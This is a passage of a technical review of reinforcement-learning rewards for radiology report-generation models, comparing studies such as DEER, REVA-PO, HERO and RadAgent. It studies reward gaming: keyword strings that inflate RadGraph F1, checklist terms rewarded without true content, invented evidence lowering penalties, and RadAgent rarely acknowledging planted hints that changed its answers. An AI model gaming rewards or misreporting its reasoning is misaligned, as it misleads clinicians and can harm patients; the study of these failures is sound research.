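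Ranjit and colleagues tested how well models detect five dangerous conditions on 1,047 chest X-rays from an Indian hospital network. MedGemma found none of the cases of pneumoperitoneum, free air in the abdomen that can mean a perforated bowel. An average score would not have revealed this. For their own model, CARE-X, they tested a classifier attached to the supervised version, not the reports the model wrote after reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether training on clinical scores made those reports better or worse at naming these conditions.

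The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Each of the five conditions appeared in 2.6% to 5.2% of the X-rays, or about 27 to 54 patients. To estimate a miss rate of around 20% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a test needs about 60 patients with the condition. If 3% of patients have it, a random sample must include about 2,000 patients. Researchers can reach 60 sooner by deliberately adding critical cases, provided they exclude those cases from the overall average, which would otherwise reflect a much sicker population than the hospital sees.

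## Clinical harm and fluent wording

Error counts do not measure how clear a report is. Doctors need clear reports, but clear wording may also make a wrong report more convincing. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had radiologists grade errors and clarity separately, so their results show how closely the two are related.

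### Clear reports with serious errors

The study used chest X-rays of 478 adults who came to the emergency department of a Seoul hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest CT on the same day. A radiologist or radiology resident had already written a report on each X-ray during routine care. The team generated five more reports per X-ray, one each from AIRead (from the Korean company Soombit.ai), Lingshu (Alibaba), MAIRA-2 (Microsoft), MedGemma (Google DeepMind) and MedVersa (Harvard). Each model received one frontal image and no clinical information.

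Three thoracic radiologists graded all the reports in random order without knowing who or what had written them, giving 1,434 ratings per source. For each report, they assigned a RADPEER grade, judged whether it was acceptable for clinical use with at most minor edits, noted any hallucinations and scored the language from 1 to 5. Language scores of 4 and 5 count as clear in the table.

| Source | Median words | Clear language | Grade 3b | Grade 2b or 3b | Acceptable |
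|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 78.1% | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 10 | 82.9% | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 88.0% | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 78.4% | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 69.7% | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 88.4% | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% |

The two sources with the clearest language, MedVersa and Lingshu, also had the highest rates of 3b, the grade for a clinically significant error that the reader should have avoided. For Lingshu, the percentage of ratings with clear language and the percentage with a 3b add up to 131%, so at least 31% of its ratings were for clearly written reports with such an error.

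The CT scans confirm that Lingshu missed many findings. Its reports mentioned a lung opacity in 16% of the patients who had one on CT, a pleural effusion in 21%, and none of the nine pneumothoraces. An X-ray cannot show everything that a CT can, but radiologists reported 61% of the opacities, 43% of the effusions and seven of the pneumothoraces. In one patient, a 26-year-old man with chest pain, Lingshu left out a large right pneumothorax that the other models described.

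MedGemma's language, by contrast, was the least clear, but its rate of clinically significant errors (2b or 3b) was not statistically different from the radiologists'. Its long reports tended to list possibilities. For the 26-year-old, it suggested that the lung tissue compressed by the pneumothorax might be a tumour, an infection, fluid or consolidation. It also mentioned a lung opacity in 52% of the patients who had none on CT, compared with 15% for the radiologists. Lim and colleagues suggest that exhaustive lists score well on RADPEER because it mainly measures agreement with the report as a whole. If so, a reward based only on RADPEER grades could teach a model to list every possibility, and a clarity score would be a useful check.

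AIRead's results suggest that a report can be both clear and accurate. But two of the five authors own shares in Soombit.ai, where one is chief technical officer and the other is medical director. Woo Hyeon Lim, who has no ties to the company, controlled the data and the analysis, and was also one of the three graders. AIRead was also trained on reports from 11 Korean hospitals, so its short reports probably resembled the reports the graders were used to. The contrast between Lingshu and MedGemma does not depend on AIRead.

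That contrast has its own weaknesses. Hiding each report's source cannot have worked perfectly when one model wrote 275 words and the radiologists wrote five. The team also prompted the models differently, asking Lingshu for findings and an impression in a fixed format but telling MedGemma only "Describe this X-ray" (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, supplement to the journal version). A better prompt might have made MedGemma's reports shorter and clearer. The radiologists' error rate may also be unusually high, because a strike by trainee doctors added to the workload of senior radiologists for part of the study.

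The hallucination rates ranged from 0.3% for AIRead to 17.4% for MAIRA-2, but they exclude invented findings. Lim and colleagues counted only information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a measurement, the patient's history or a comparison with an earlier scan. They classed invented findings as false positives, as when Lingshu reported a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman who did not have one.

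Fluent wording may also make errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but notes that the studies it found did not test it directly. It describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The suggestions were categories, not prose, so the experiment shows only that radiologists often follow wrong advice. If clear prose makes advice more persuasive, Lingshu's errors could be more dangerous than the same errors in a clumsily written report.

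### Adding wording to a clinical reward

Training rewards usually measure how closely a report's wording matches the reference report, using BLEU or a similar metric, and rarely measure clarity. A clear 32-word report would score badly against a five-word reference. A BLEU reward therefore mostly teaches a model the style of the hospital that supplied the reports. Radiologists may still want that, since a draft in a familiar style probably takes less editing.

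Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, tested when to add such a score. Their method, DEER, trains a three-billion-parameter chest X-ray model with a variant of GRPO and the reward

$$r = F_1 + \gamma \cdot \text{BLEU-2}$$

Here $F_1$ compares the CheXbert labels of the candidate and reference reports, and BLEU-2 compares their words and word pairs. The team tried leaving BLEU-2 out, including it from the start with $\gamma = 0.25$, and adding it only in a second phase. They measured the wording of the finished reports with BLEU-4, which also counts matching runs of three and four words.

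| Training on MIMIC-CXR | Clinical F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| F1 only | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| F1 and BLEU from the start | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| F1 first, BLEU added later | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Training on F1 alone halved BLEU-4, and the staged version restored it to about its level after supervised fine-tuning. Lu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that a mixed reward makes the model sacrifice accuracy for style, but the evidence for that is thin. The staged and mixed versions differ in F1 by only 0.006, and if F1 varies between reports with a standard deviation of 0.3, each average over the 3,858 test reports has a standard error of about 0.005. The difference in BLEU-4 is more convincing.

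Another result suggests that wording and clinical content are partly linked. The staged model above was trained on a selected 20% of the data. A version trained on all the data had the same F1 (0.516) but higher BLEU-4 (0.125 against 0.097) and GREEN (0.311 against 0.258) scores. The paper attributes the better wording scores to greater exposure to stock phrases. But GREEN counts clinically significant errors, so the extra data may also have improved details that CheXbert's 14 labels leave out, such as the side or size of an effusion.

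Chen and colleagues, who built the model with an adjustable balance between precision and recall, found no conflict between clinical accuracy and wording. Their reward weights the clinical score at 90% and wording at 10%. Compared with training on wording alone, adding the clinical score raised F1 from 0.459 to 0.571 and BLEU-4 from 0.153 to 0.159. This is compatible with the DEER result, because Chen and colleagues added a clinical score to a wording reward, while DEER added wording to a clinical one. Without a run on the clinical score alone, their results can't show whether the 10% weight on wording reduced accuracy.

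Wang, Gao and colleagues staged their training in the opposite order. Their chest X-ray reward begins with wording, medical terms and format, then gradually shifts to a language model's judgement of accuracy, relevance and completeness, which ends with 90% of the weight. In the early phase, one report scored well on wording while stating both that there were "diffuse interstitial opacities" and that the lungs were clear. The finished model scored 0.544 on RaTEScore, against 0.525 for a model trained with a fixed 50–50 split. The shift could have helped because of its order or because it gave accuracy more weight overall. A comparison with a fixed 10–90 split would have helped to separate these explanations.

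The two staged experiments therefore don't settle which should come first, but in both, the clinical part of the reward has most of the nominal weight by the end of training.

### The case for training on wording

Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) argue in *REVA-PO* for using BLEU-4 as the only reward. They trained a seven-billion-parameter chest X-ray model with a modified GRPO, sampling four reports per image. They first considered two clinical rewards. One was CheXpert F1, which uses an older program than CheXbert to label the same 14 observations. Every run with this reward collapsed early in training.

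The other was RadGraph F1, which they rejected because it can reward strings of keywords. They compared two candidate reports for a normal X-ray. The first describes it in ordinary sentences and gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.500. The second begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" and gets 0.750. BLEU-4 ranks them correctly, giving the first 0.167 and the second 0.029.

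BLEU-4 also gave better results in training:

| Reward | BLEU-4 | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.118 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.506 |

Guo and colleagues found that BLEU-4 training raised clinical scores, which is good evidence that a wording reward can improve clinical accuracy. The scores rose whether or not the model had been given a disease classifier's predictions in its prompt before reinforcement learning, so those predictions do not fully explain the improvement. Gundersen and colleagues similarly found that training on GLEU, a relative of BLEU, improved every clinical score they measured.

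Guo and colleagues make a weaker case against clinical rewards. The model trained on RadGraph F1 improved slightly on BLEU-4, so it evidently did not learn to write strings of keywords. The penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model may have prevented this. They attribute the collapse under CheXpert F1 to how much the score varies within a group. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a reward that varies more does not produce larger advantages. DEER trained on nearly the same kind of score without collapsing, using eight reports per image and larger batches. The collapse may therefore have more to do with the training setup than with clinical F1 itself.

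Part of the gain in accuracy came from the modified GRPO, which adjusts the penalty for each report and periodically restarts from the best version so far. With the same BLEU-4 reward but a fixed penalty, F1 reached only 0.484. Without the restarts, it reached 0.481.

### Where wording and accuracy disagree

To explain why BLEU-4 works, Guo and colleagues sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation images and calculated each report's advantage under BLEU-4 and under CheXpert F1. Before training, the two advantages had the same sign for 75.6% of the reports, whereas unrelated scores would agree about half the time. Both scores would have pushed the model in the same direction on those reports, but not on the other 24%, or roughly 2,080 reports.

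Some of these cases are probably harmless ties. If all four reports have the same labels, clinical F1 gives each an advantage of zero, which cannot match the positive or negative sign from BLEU-4.

A report can closely match the reference's wording and still get the diagnosis wrong. Suppose the reference report says "There is a large right pneumothorax. The heart size is normal." One candidate says "There is no right pneumothorax. The heart size is normal." Another says "Large pneumothorax on the right. Normal heart size." Ignoring punctuation, the dangerous candidate has a BLEU-4 of 0.64, while the correct one has a BLEU-4 of zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Training a model on BLEU-4 alone would therefore favor the report that denies the pneumothorax.

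A report may also be unsafe when the scores agree. If a candidate report places a right-sided pneumothorax on the left, BLEU-4 barely changes and CheXpert F1 does not change at all, because its labels do not record the side.

After training, agreement on the sign rose to 80.5%, and the share of groups in which the same report ranked best on both scores rose from 61.9% to 78.2%. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that good wording and correct diagnosis had become strongly coupled. The reports may also have become more alike. If all four reports in a group are identical, both scores tie, and the formulas for these percentages can count the tie as agreement.

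The percentages alone don't show how much harm the disagreements would cause. BLEU-4 is a reasonable substitute for a clinical score if most of the disagreements concern whether the report mentions mild scarring, but a dangerous one if they are concentrated among patients with a pneumothorax. Radiologists could find out which is the case by grading a few hundred of the roughly 2,080 reports by severity.

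### Rewards that do not require the image

BLEU-4 compares the whole candidate with a reference report for the same patient, whereas a model can earn 65% of the *DobicVLM* reward without using the X-ray. The other 35% depends on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the candidate and reference impressions share in the same order.

The 65% does not directly measure influence on training, because the heading and length terms cancel out once every report in a GRPO group has the right headings and an acceptable length. The anatomical checklist can still have influence, because it rewards a report for each structure it names. Suppose one report names every structure on the list and its impression has a ROUGE-L of 0.3, while another names 60% of them and its impression has a ROUGE-L of 0.6. The checklist and overlap terms give the first report 0.30 + 0.105 = 0.405 and the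 second 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.39. The first report scores higher even if it says nothing true about the structures it names.

Four Nigerian physicians, two of them radiologists, compared the finished model with the original MedGemma on 69 chest X-rays. The table gives the share of ratings that were acceptable.

| Criterion | MedGemma | DobicVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate impression | 26.3% | 27.2% |
| Medical terminology | 83.2% | 86.5% |
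| Few invented findings | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Completeness | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| Appropriate referral | 48.3% | 30.9% |

The gain in impression accuracy amounts to less than one case in 69. Terminology improved a little, while completeness fell despite the checklist, perhaps because the model can name a structure without describing it usefully. The largest change was a drop in referrals, meaning recommendations for follow-up or further imaging. The paper calls the losses in completeness and referrals minor trade-offs, but a missing referral can leave a patient without a scan they need. It suggests the reward may be responsible, since it scores overlap with the impression and has no term for recommendations. The comparison cannot confirm this, because DobicVLM also had supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 reports and there are no results for the model before GRPO.

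The reward for the CT model *NV-Reason-CT* is better balanced. It gives up to 2.0 points for the correct list of findings and up to 0.5 for headings and layout, so 80% of the available points depend on what the scan shows.

### A sum, stages or a gate

A designer who wants both safe and readable reports can combine a clinical score $C$ and a wording score $W$ in at least three ways. A weighted sum uses $C + \gamma W$ throughout. Staged training uses $C$ alone and then switches to the sum. A gate gives credit for wording only if the report has no serious error:

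$$r = C + g\,\gamma W, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the report has no serious error} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a reference report lists five findings, including a tension pneumothorax and a calcified aorta. The clinical score is the share of these findings that a candidate mentions, and $\gamma$ is 0.25, as in DEER. The last three columns show the advantages that GRPO would assign to four candidates.

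| Candidate | $C$ | $W$ | Clinical score only | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, clumsy | 1.0 | 0.2 | +1.73 | +1.10 | +1.31 |
| Omits calcification, fluent | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.58 | +0.08 | +0.63 |
| Omits pneumothorax, fluent | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.58 | +0.42 | −0.97 |
| Omits pneumothorax, clumsy | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.58 | −1.61 | −0.97 |

The summed reward gives the fluent report that omits the pneumothorax a positive advantage, so training makes that report more likely, whereas the gated reward gives both reports that omit it the same negative advantage.

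Staged training uses the clinical column first and the sum column later, so in the second phase it scores these four reports exactly as the sum does. It protects against reports that omit a pneumothorax only through the first phase, which should have made them rarer. This may work well for common findings, but the second phase does not protect against omitting a rare finding that the model has not learned by the end of the first.

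Severity weights would fix much of the problem with the summed score. If missing the pneumothorax cut the clinical score to 0.4, the fluent report's total would fall to 0.6, far below the 0.975 for the report that omits only the calcification. In general, better wording can outweigh an error only if $\gamma$ times the gap in the wording score exceeds the gap in the clinical score. The gate also needs severity weights, because without them a report that omits three trivial findings could score below one that omits only the pneumothorax.

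Even with severity weights, the sum fails when every report in the group makes the same serious error. The clinical scores then cancel out, and GRPO scales the differences in wording up to full size, however small $\gamma$ is. If the error is a missed pneumothorax, the model learns to write more fluent reports that still miss it. With the gate, these reports get no reward for wording, so the group has no effect on training.

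Such ties are common. Lu, Yuan and colleagues checked groups of reports on randomly chosen training images and found that in 35.5% of the groups, every report had the same clinical F1. Many of those groups presumably tied because every report was right, in which case letting wording break the tie does no harm.

The designer can also limit the problem by standardising each score separately before adding them, as *GDPO* (2026) proposes for language models in general. If the designer then multiplies the wording advantage by 0.25, wording has a quarter of its full influence in a tied group. But the model would still learn a little from the wording of reports that are all dangerously wrong.

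The gate's main weakness is that it depends on a judge to recognise serious errors. If the judge wrongly flags the report that omits only the calcification, that report gets the same reward as the two that omit the pneumothorax. This could happen often, since GPT-5.1 with a single prompt flagged more than half of the harmless changes as significant errors in the yes-or-no test on chest X-ray reports described earlier. If the judge misses a serious error, the gate stays open and the reward becomes an ordinary sum.

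A softer gate, which reduces credit instead of removing it, does less harm when it flags an error by mistake. *MedGuardBench* (2026), which does not involve images, trains models to decide whether a medical case is safe and to name the kinds of risk. The model earns 0.5 for the right verdict and up to 2.0 for naming the risks, but a wrong verdict cuts the credit for risks to a quarter. Leaving aside small bonuses and penalties, a wrong verdict earns at most 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.5, which is the least a right verdict can earn. A designer could likewise make the reduction in a radiology gate large enough that perfect wording never makes up for a serious error.

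There is little direct evidence on how gates perform in radiology. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) found that models trained with a simple gate reached similar final performance in fewer rounds of training, but they wrote notes of medical conversations, not reports on images. Staging has been easier to test because it needs no judge of severity, and DEER's results suggest that staging reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all.

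A model could use both, training first on a severity-weighted clinical score and then on a gated reward that also scores wording. By the second phase, most reports should be free of serious errors, so the gate would rarely close on common findings. It would matter mainly for rare findings the model had not learned in the first phase.

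## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the report

When a model's report omits a lung nodule, the model may have failed to detect it (a perceptual error) or detected it and misjudged it (an interpretive error). A score based only on the final report is the same in both cases. A model that makes the first error may need more training in locating small findings, while one that makes the second needs to learn how nodules differ from scars.

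Some models write out their reasoning before the answer, so researchers can inspect it. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five general models from August 2025 on 50 hard X-ray, CT and MRI cases. The best model scored 30%, compared with 83% for board-certified radiologists. The team sorted the errors in the models' reasoning into perceptual, interpretive and communication errors, much as RADPEER reviewers can.

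Estimates of which kind of error is most common vary widely. In *Medical thinking with multiple images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 202 reasoning steps from diagnostic questions with several images each. Of the 44 steps with errors, 77% involved misreading an image and 23% faulty reasoning. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists sorted 100 wrong answers about brain imaging and attributed 51% to faulty reasoning from correctly observed features, 27% to missed or misread features, 13% to invented features and 9% to missing knowledge. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first study counted steps and the second counted whole answers.

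Yao and colleagues also gave models an expert's description of each image, which raised their accuracy. The models' own descriptions helped little or made the answers worse. This suggests that reading the images was the main obstacle. The test works even if a model's written reasoning doesn't accurately reflect how it reached its answer.

### Credit for findings in the right place

To reward a step, the training program has to find it in the output and compare it with something. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) had their model reason in a fixed format before writing the report. The model lists regions of the chest, each with box coordinates and a short description. The correct boxes and descriptions come from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset that links phrases in MIMIC-CXR reports to 38 anatomical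 regions.

The program compares each box with the correct one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It scores the description by RadGraph F1, written $F$ here. The reward for a region is then

$$R = \text{IoU} + \mathbf{1}[\text{IoU} > 0.25]\, F$$

The second term counts only if the IoU exceeds 0.25. Suppose the model describes an effusion at the base of the left lung well enough for an $F$ of 0.8. With an IoU of 0.6, the reward is 1.4. If the model draws the box on the right lung instead, the reward is zero, whereas a plain sum would still give 0.8. A gate that credits wording only in reports without serious errors works the same way.

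Musinguzi and colleagues compared the parts of the reward using a quarter of the training data.

| Reward on the reasoning | RadGraph F1 | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 21.2 | 5.4 | 55.2 |
| Location only | 20.7 | 6.6 | 52.3 |
| Description only | 20.3 | 4.7 | 54.3 |
| Both, with the gate | 23.7 | 7.9 | 55.3 |

Using either the location reward or the description reward alone gave a slightly lower RadGraph F1 than using neither. With only the location reward, the model drew good boxes but repeated the same finding in different regions. With only the description reward, it attached correct findings to the wrong regions.

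The evidence for the gate itself is weaker. The team also tried an IoU threshold of 0, which should keep the location reward and almost remove the gate. The results match the description-only row to two decimal places on all five metrics. The two rows probably come from a single run, in which case the paper lacks either a description-only result or a nearly ungated one. The reward also includes RadGraph F1, which is the paper's main measure of clinical accuracy.

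An IoU threshold of 0.25 is also easy to meet. A box of the right size still has an IoU of 0.33 when it is shifted sideways by half its width. Because the lungs and heart occupy similar positions on most frontal chest X-rays, a model might pass by drawing the same average boxes on every image. Such boxes would be a useful baseline. Even a perfect box around a lung does not show that the model detected the pneumothorax inside it, because the boxes mark anatomy, not abnormalities.

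### Separate rewards for the text and the labels

*HERO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem: GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. Its chest X-ray model first writes its findings as free text, then summarises them as a list of 14 labels. Zhao and colleagues call the free text "reasoning", although in other models it would be the report.

HERO computes nine scores, $R_1$ to $R_9$, with weights $w_k$. The first four measure the quality of the text, the last two measure the accuracy of the labels, and the three in between check the output's validity and whether the text supports the labels. The text and the labels get separate rewards:

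$$r^{\text{text}} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k R_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=5}^{7} w_k R_k, \qquad r^{\text{labels}} = \sum_{k=5}^{9} w_k R_k$$

GRPO standardises each reward within the group and applies the resulting advantage only to the part of the output which that reward scores. A good description can therefore become more likely even when the label that follows it is wrong. HERO also gives more weight to tokens that carry diagnostic meaning, such as "cardiomegaly", than to words like "the".

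Finally, a gate scales the update for the whole output. It depends on $C$, the average of a score for each disease:

| Reference report | Model's label | Affirmed in the model's text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Yes | +1 |
| Present | Present | No | +0.5 |
| Present | Absent | Yes | −0.5 |
| Present | Absent | No | −1 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | −0.5 |
| Absent | Present | No | −1 |
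| Absent | Absent | Yes | −1 |
| Absent | Absent | No | +1 |

If the model describes a disease but leaves it out of its labels, the penalty is half what it would be for missing the disease entirely. This is close to the radiologists' distinction between failing to see a finding and mishandling it afterwards. But the table also halves the penalty for a false label if the text contains an invented description to match, so a model that reports a pneumothorax absent from the reference is penalized less if it also makes up evidence for it.

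The scores do not depend on a disease's severity. If $p$ is the probability that the reference report contains a disease, a model earns $1.5p - 0.5$ on average for affirming it in both its reasoning and its report, and $1 - 2p$ for leaving it out of both. Affirming the disease gives the higher average score when $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%, whether the disease is a pneumothorax or a minor abnormality.

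The gate multiplies the update by $\phi = 1/(1+e^{-5C})$. If all 14 labels can be scored and the model misses only a pneumothorax, $C$ is 0.86 and $\phi$ is 0.986, compared with 0.993 for a perfect output, so a single dangerous omission barely changes the update's size. The gate also shrinks negative updates as much as positive ones. When $C$ is −0.5, the update is only 8% of its normal size, so training does little to discourage some of the model's worst reports.

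Zhao and colleagues added the parts one at a time, then removed the gate from the full method:

| Training on MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph F1 | Micro F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.317 | 0.558 | 0.483 | 1.342 |
| + separate advantages | 0.348 | 0.572 | 0.501 | 1.372 |
| + token weights | 0.343 | 0.569 | 0.518 | 1.345 |
| + gate (full HERO) | 0.354 | 0.574 | 0.498 | 1.178 |
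| Full HERO without the gate | 0.298 | 0.561 | 0.461 | 1.036 |

Separate advantages account for most of the gain in RadGraph F1. The gate's effect is hard to judge. Adding it lowered GREEN, and removing it improved RadCliQ, although the paper lists that change as a loss. The version with token weights and the version without the gate appear to be nearly the same method, yet their RadGraph F1 scores differ by 0.045, more than HERO's gain over plain GRPO (0.037). They may differ in whether the reward includes the score for matching text and labels. If they don't, the gap is a sign of how much results vary between runs.

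Agreement between the text and the labels is also easy to achieve, and it doesn't show that a model is right about the image. Only 0.1% of HERO's positive disease labels lacked support in its own text, compared with 0.2% for LLaVA-1.5, a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Yet for each model, about 51% of the diseases that its text described as present or possible were not positive in the reference report.

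### Does reasoning improve the report?

Gundersen and colleagues tested this by training two versions of RadVLM, one that reasons before writing the report and one that writes it directly. They used the same RadCliQ reward for both, and it covered only the final report.

| Measure | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| CheXbert F1, micro | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| GREEN | 32.7 | 32.9 |
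| RadCliQ (lower is better) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Locating abnormalities (mAP) | 45.9 | 43.9 |

Reasoning made almost no difference to the reports and left the model slightly worse at locating abnormalities, which the team trained as a separate task with its own reward. When they applied the same training to Qwen3-VL, a general model, the reasoning version did worse on both tasks. Reasoning also takes more computation for every report.

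One possible explanation is that the reasoning examples were poor. A larger model wrote about 28,000 of them after seeing the image and the correct answer, so they may have justified the answer but been of little use for learning to find it. Gundersen and colleagues tried other ways of producing examples and suggest that future work use reasoning written by radiologists.

Musinguzi and colleagues offer another explanation, that reasoning fails to help when nothing checks it. In their experiments, rewarding only the final report gave a RadGraph F1 of 21.0, rewarding only the reasoning gave 23.2, and rewarding both gave 27.9. This is good evidence that rewarding the reasoning helps a model that reasons. But they didn't apply reinforcement learning to a version of their model without reasoning, so the results don't show that reasoning beats writing the report directly. The best earlier evidence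 on that question is the RadVLM comparison, which found no benefit from reasoning.

Readable reasoning may have other uses, such as letting a radiologist check where a finding came from. In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) trained a chest CT system that works through a checklist and calls specialised tools before finalising a report. The system stopped following the checklist when it wasn't rewarded for its sequence of steps. Adding that reward from the start of training lowered report quality, so the team introduced it later.

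They also planted hints in the prompt, some of them false. RadAgent kept a correct answer despite a false hint in 83.7% of cases, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat, the model that writes RadAgent's first draft. When a hint changed RadAgent's answer, its report or recorded steps acknowledged the hint only 37% of the time. A radiologist who relied on those steps would often be misled about why RadAgent gave its answer.

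### Severity of errors in reasoning

No study appears to have graded errors in reasoning steps by their consequences for the patient, though several come close. Yao and colleagues marked whether a step was critical to the diagnosis, but a step can be critical to a diagnosis that hardly affects treatment. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), two radiologists and a resident graded the likely harm from choosing each wrong answer to a question, but not the harm from errors in the reasoning behind it.

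*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) had two experts grade how badly models misread images. An error was severe if it could significantly compromise later reasoning or the diagnosis. This scale grades the first step of image interpretation, but it measures the effect on the diagnosis more than on the patient. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), a radiologist scored how well a model's reasoning interpreted and combined findings in 20 breast-imaging cases, but did not grade the severity of errors.

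Grading reasoning steps would require deciding how to treat mistakes that the model later corrects. If a model first places a pneumothorax on the wrong side but corrects this before the report, the mistake harms nobody. Penalising it heavily could make models less likely to write down and correct their mistakes. One option is to penalise a step by the harm it would cause if it reached the report, and to reduce the penalty when the model corrects it.

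### Making honest hedging pay

A report can also state a level of confidence, in words such as "possible" or as a number, and a reward can grade that statement. HERO's gate gives no credit for hedging, because it counts "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as not affirming one.

Suppose a model states a probability $q$ that a nodule is present, and $z$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Let the reward be $-w(q-z)^2$, where $w$ is a severity weight. If the true probability is $p$, the average reward is

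$$-w\left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right]$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is best when $q = p$. With a 30% chance of a nodule and a weight of 1, the average penalty is 0.21 for answering 30%, 0.30 for answering 0% and 0.70 for answering 100%. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some plausible rules lack it. If the model gained $q$ when the nodule was present and lost $q$ when it was absent, its best answer would be 100% when $p$ was above one half and 0% when $p$ was below one half.

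The severity weight changes the size of the penalty for an inaccurate probability but not which probability is best to report. A model could therefore report its estimate of 15% for a pneumothorax, and the hospital could decide separately whether 15% is high enough to mention. The same rule can score words. If "possible" counts as 50%, its penalty is 0.25 before weighting, so it is the best choice when the probability is between 25% and 75%. Hedging on every finding would still be a bad strategy, because most findings are absent from most images.

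GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo this, much as it can override a reporting threshold. Suppose one image in five has a nodule and the model's stated confidence is 20%. The scoring rule pushes the confidence up four times as hard when the nodule is present as it pushes it down when the nodule is absent, so the two pushes balance. But if the outputs in a group differ only slightly, and only in their stated confidence, the division makes the pushes equally strong. The confidence then drifts towards zero because most images have no nodule. Dr. GRPO would avoid this.

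This may be one reason why rewarding stated confidence drives it towards 0% or 100%, a pattern that Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Separating Capability from Confidence*. They trained two small models with GRPO to answer short questions about medical images, then tested whether the models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

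| Source of confidence | Qwen3-VL-2B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Same models, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after GRPO on answers only | 0.535 | 0.506 | 0.507 and 0.502 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.822 | 0.771 | 0.613 and 0.601 |
| DualRead | 0.952 | 0.947 | 0.666 and 0.647 |

RLCR adds a proper scoring rule to the reward. It helped a great deal, though accuracy on the main dataset was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than with GRPO on answers alone. DualRead, the team's own method, leaves the trained model unchanged and adds small networks that use its internal state, just before it answers and again afterwards, to estimate the chance that the answer is right. This suggests that the models' internal states contained useful information about their reliability that their stated confidence did not convey.

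Xie and colleagues also replaced the image with one for which the same question had a different answer. When this turned a right answer into a wrong one, DualRead's confidence fell 78% of the time for Qwen3-VL and 82% for MedGemma. The confidence stated after ordinary GRPO did about as well as chance.

DualRead's advantage shrank on the other datasets, where SAPLMA, a simpler method of reading internal states, did better on AUROC. The experiments also used one short answer per question, whereas a report would need a separate confidence for each finding. Xie and colleagues leave that to future work.

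### Checks that use the image

Most of the rewards above still depend on a reference report, so they inherit its omissions. A judge that looked at the image could in principle credit a model for a nodule the radiologist overlooked.

*RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) is a test for such a judge, built from 50 abdominal and pelvic CT examinations in an emergency department. The judge receives the scan, a trainee's preliminary report and a proposed edit, but not the final report. It must decide whether the scan supports the edit, how severe the underlying discrepancy is, and whether the edit is a correction, an addition or a clarification. The 255 real edits come from differences between preliminary and final reports. Because a radiologist agreed with nearly all of them, the team added false edits, written by GPT-5.2 and checked by a radiologist.

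| Test set | Judgement | Best model result | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and false edits (274) | Supported by the scan | 69% | 48% |
| Real and false edits (274) | Severity | 56% | 51% |
| Real edits only (153) | Supported by the scan | 80% | 86% |
| Real edits only (153) | Severity | 65% | 76% |

The models, which included Gemini 3 Pro, could recognise some false edits. In grading severity, they barely beat a constant answer on the mixed set, and on real edits they did worse than answering "negligible" every time. Accuracy is a harsh measure when one grade is so common, and a constant answer would be useless as a reward because it gives every report the same grade. Still, these models would be too unreliable to set severity weights. Newer models may do better. The test relies on one radiologist's severity grades, so it doesn't show how often a second radiologist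 would have agreed with the model's grades.

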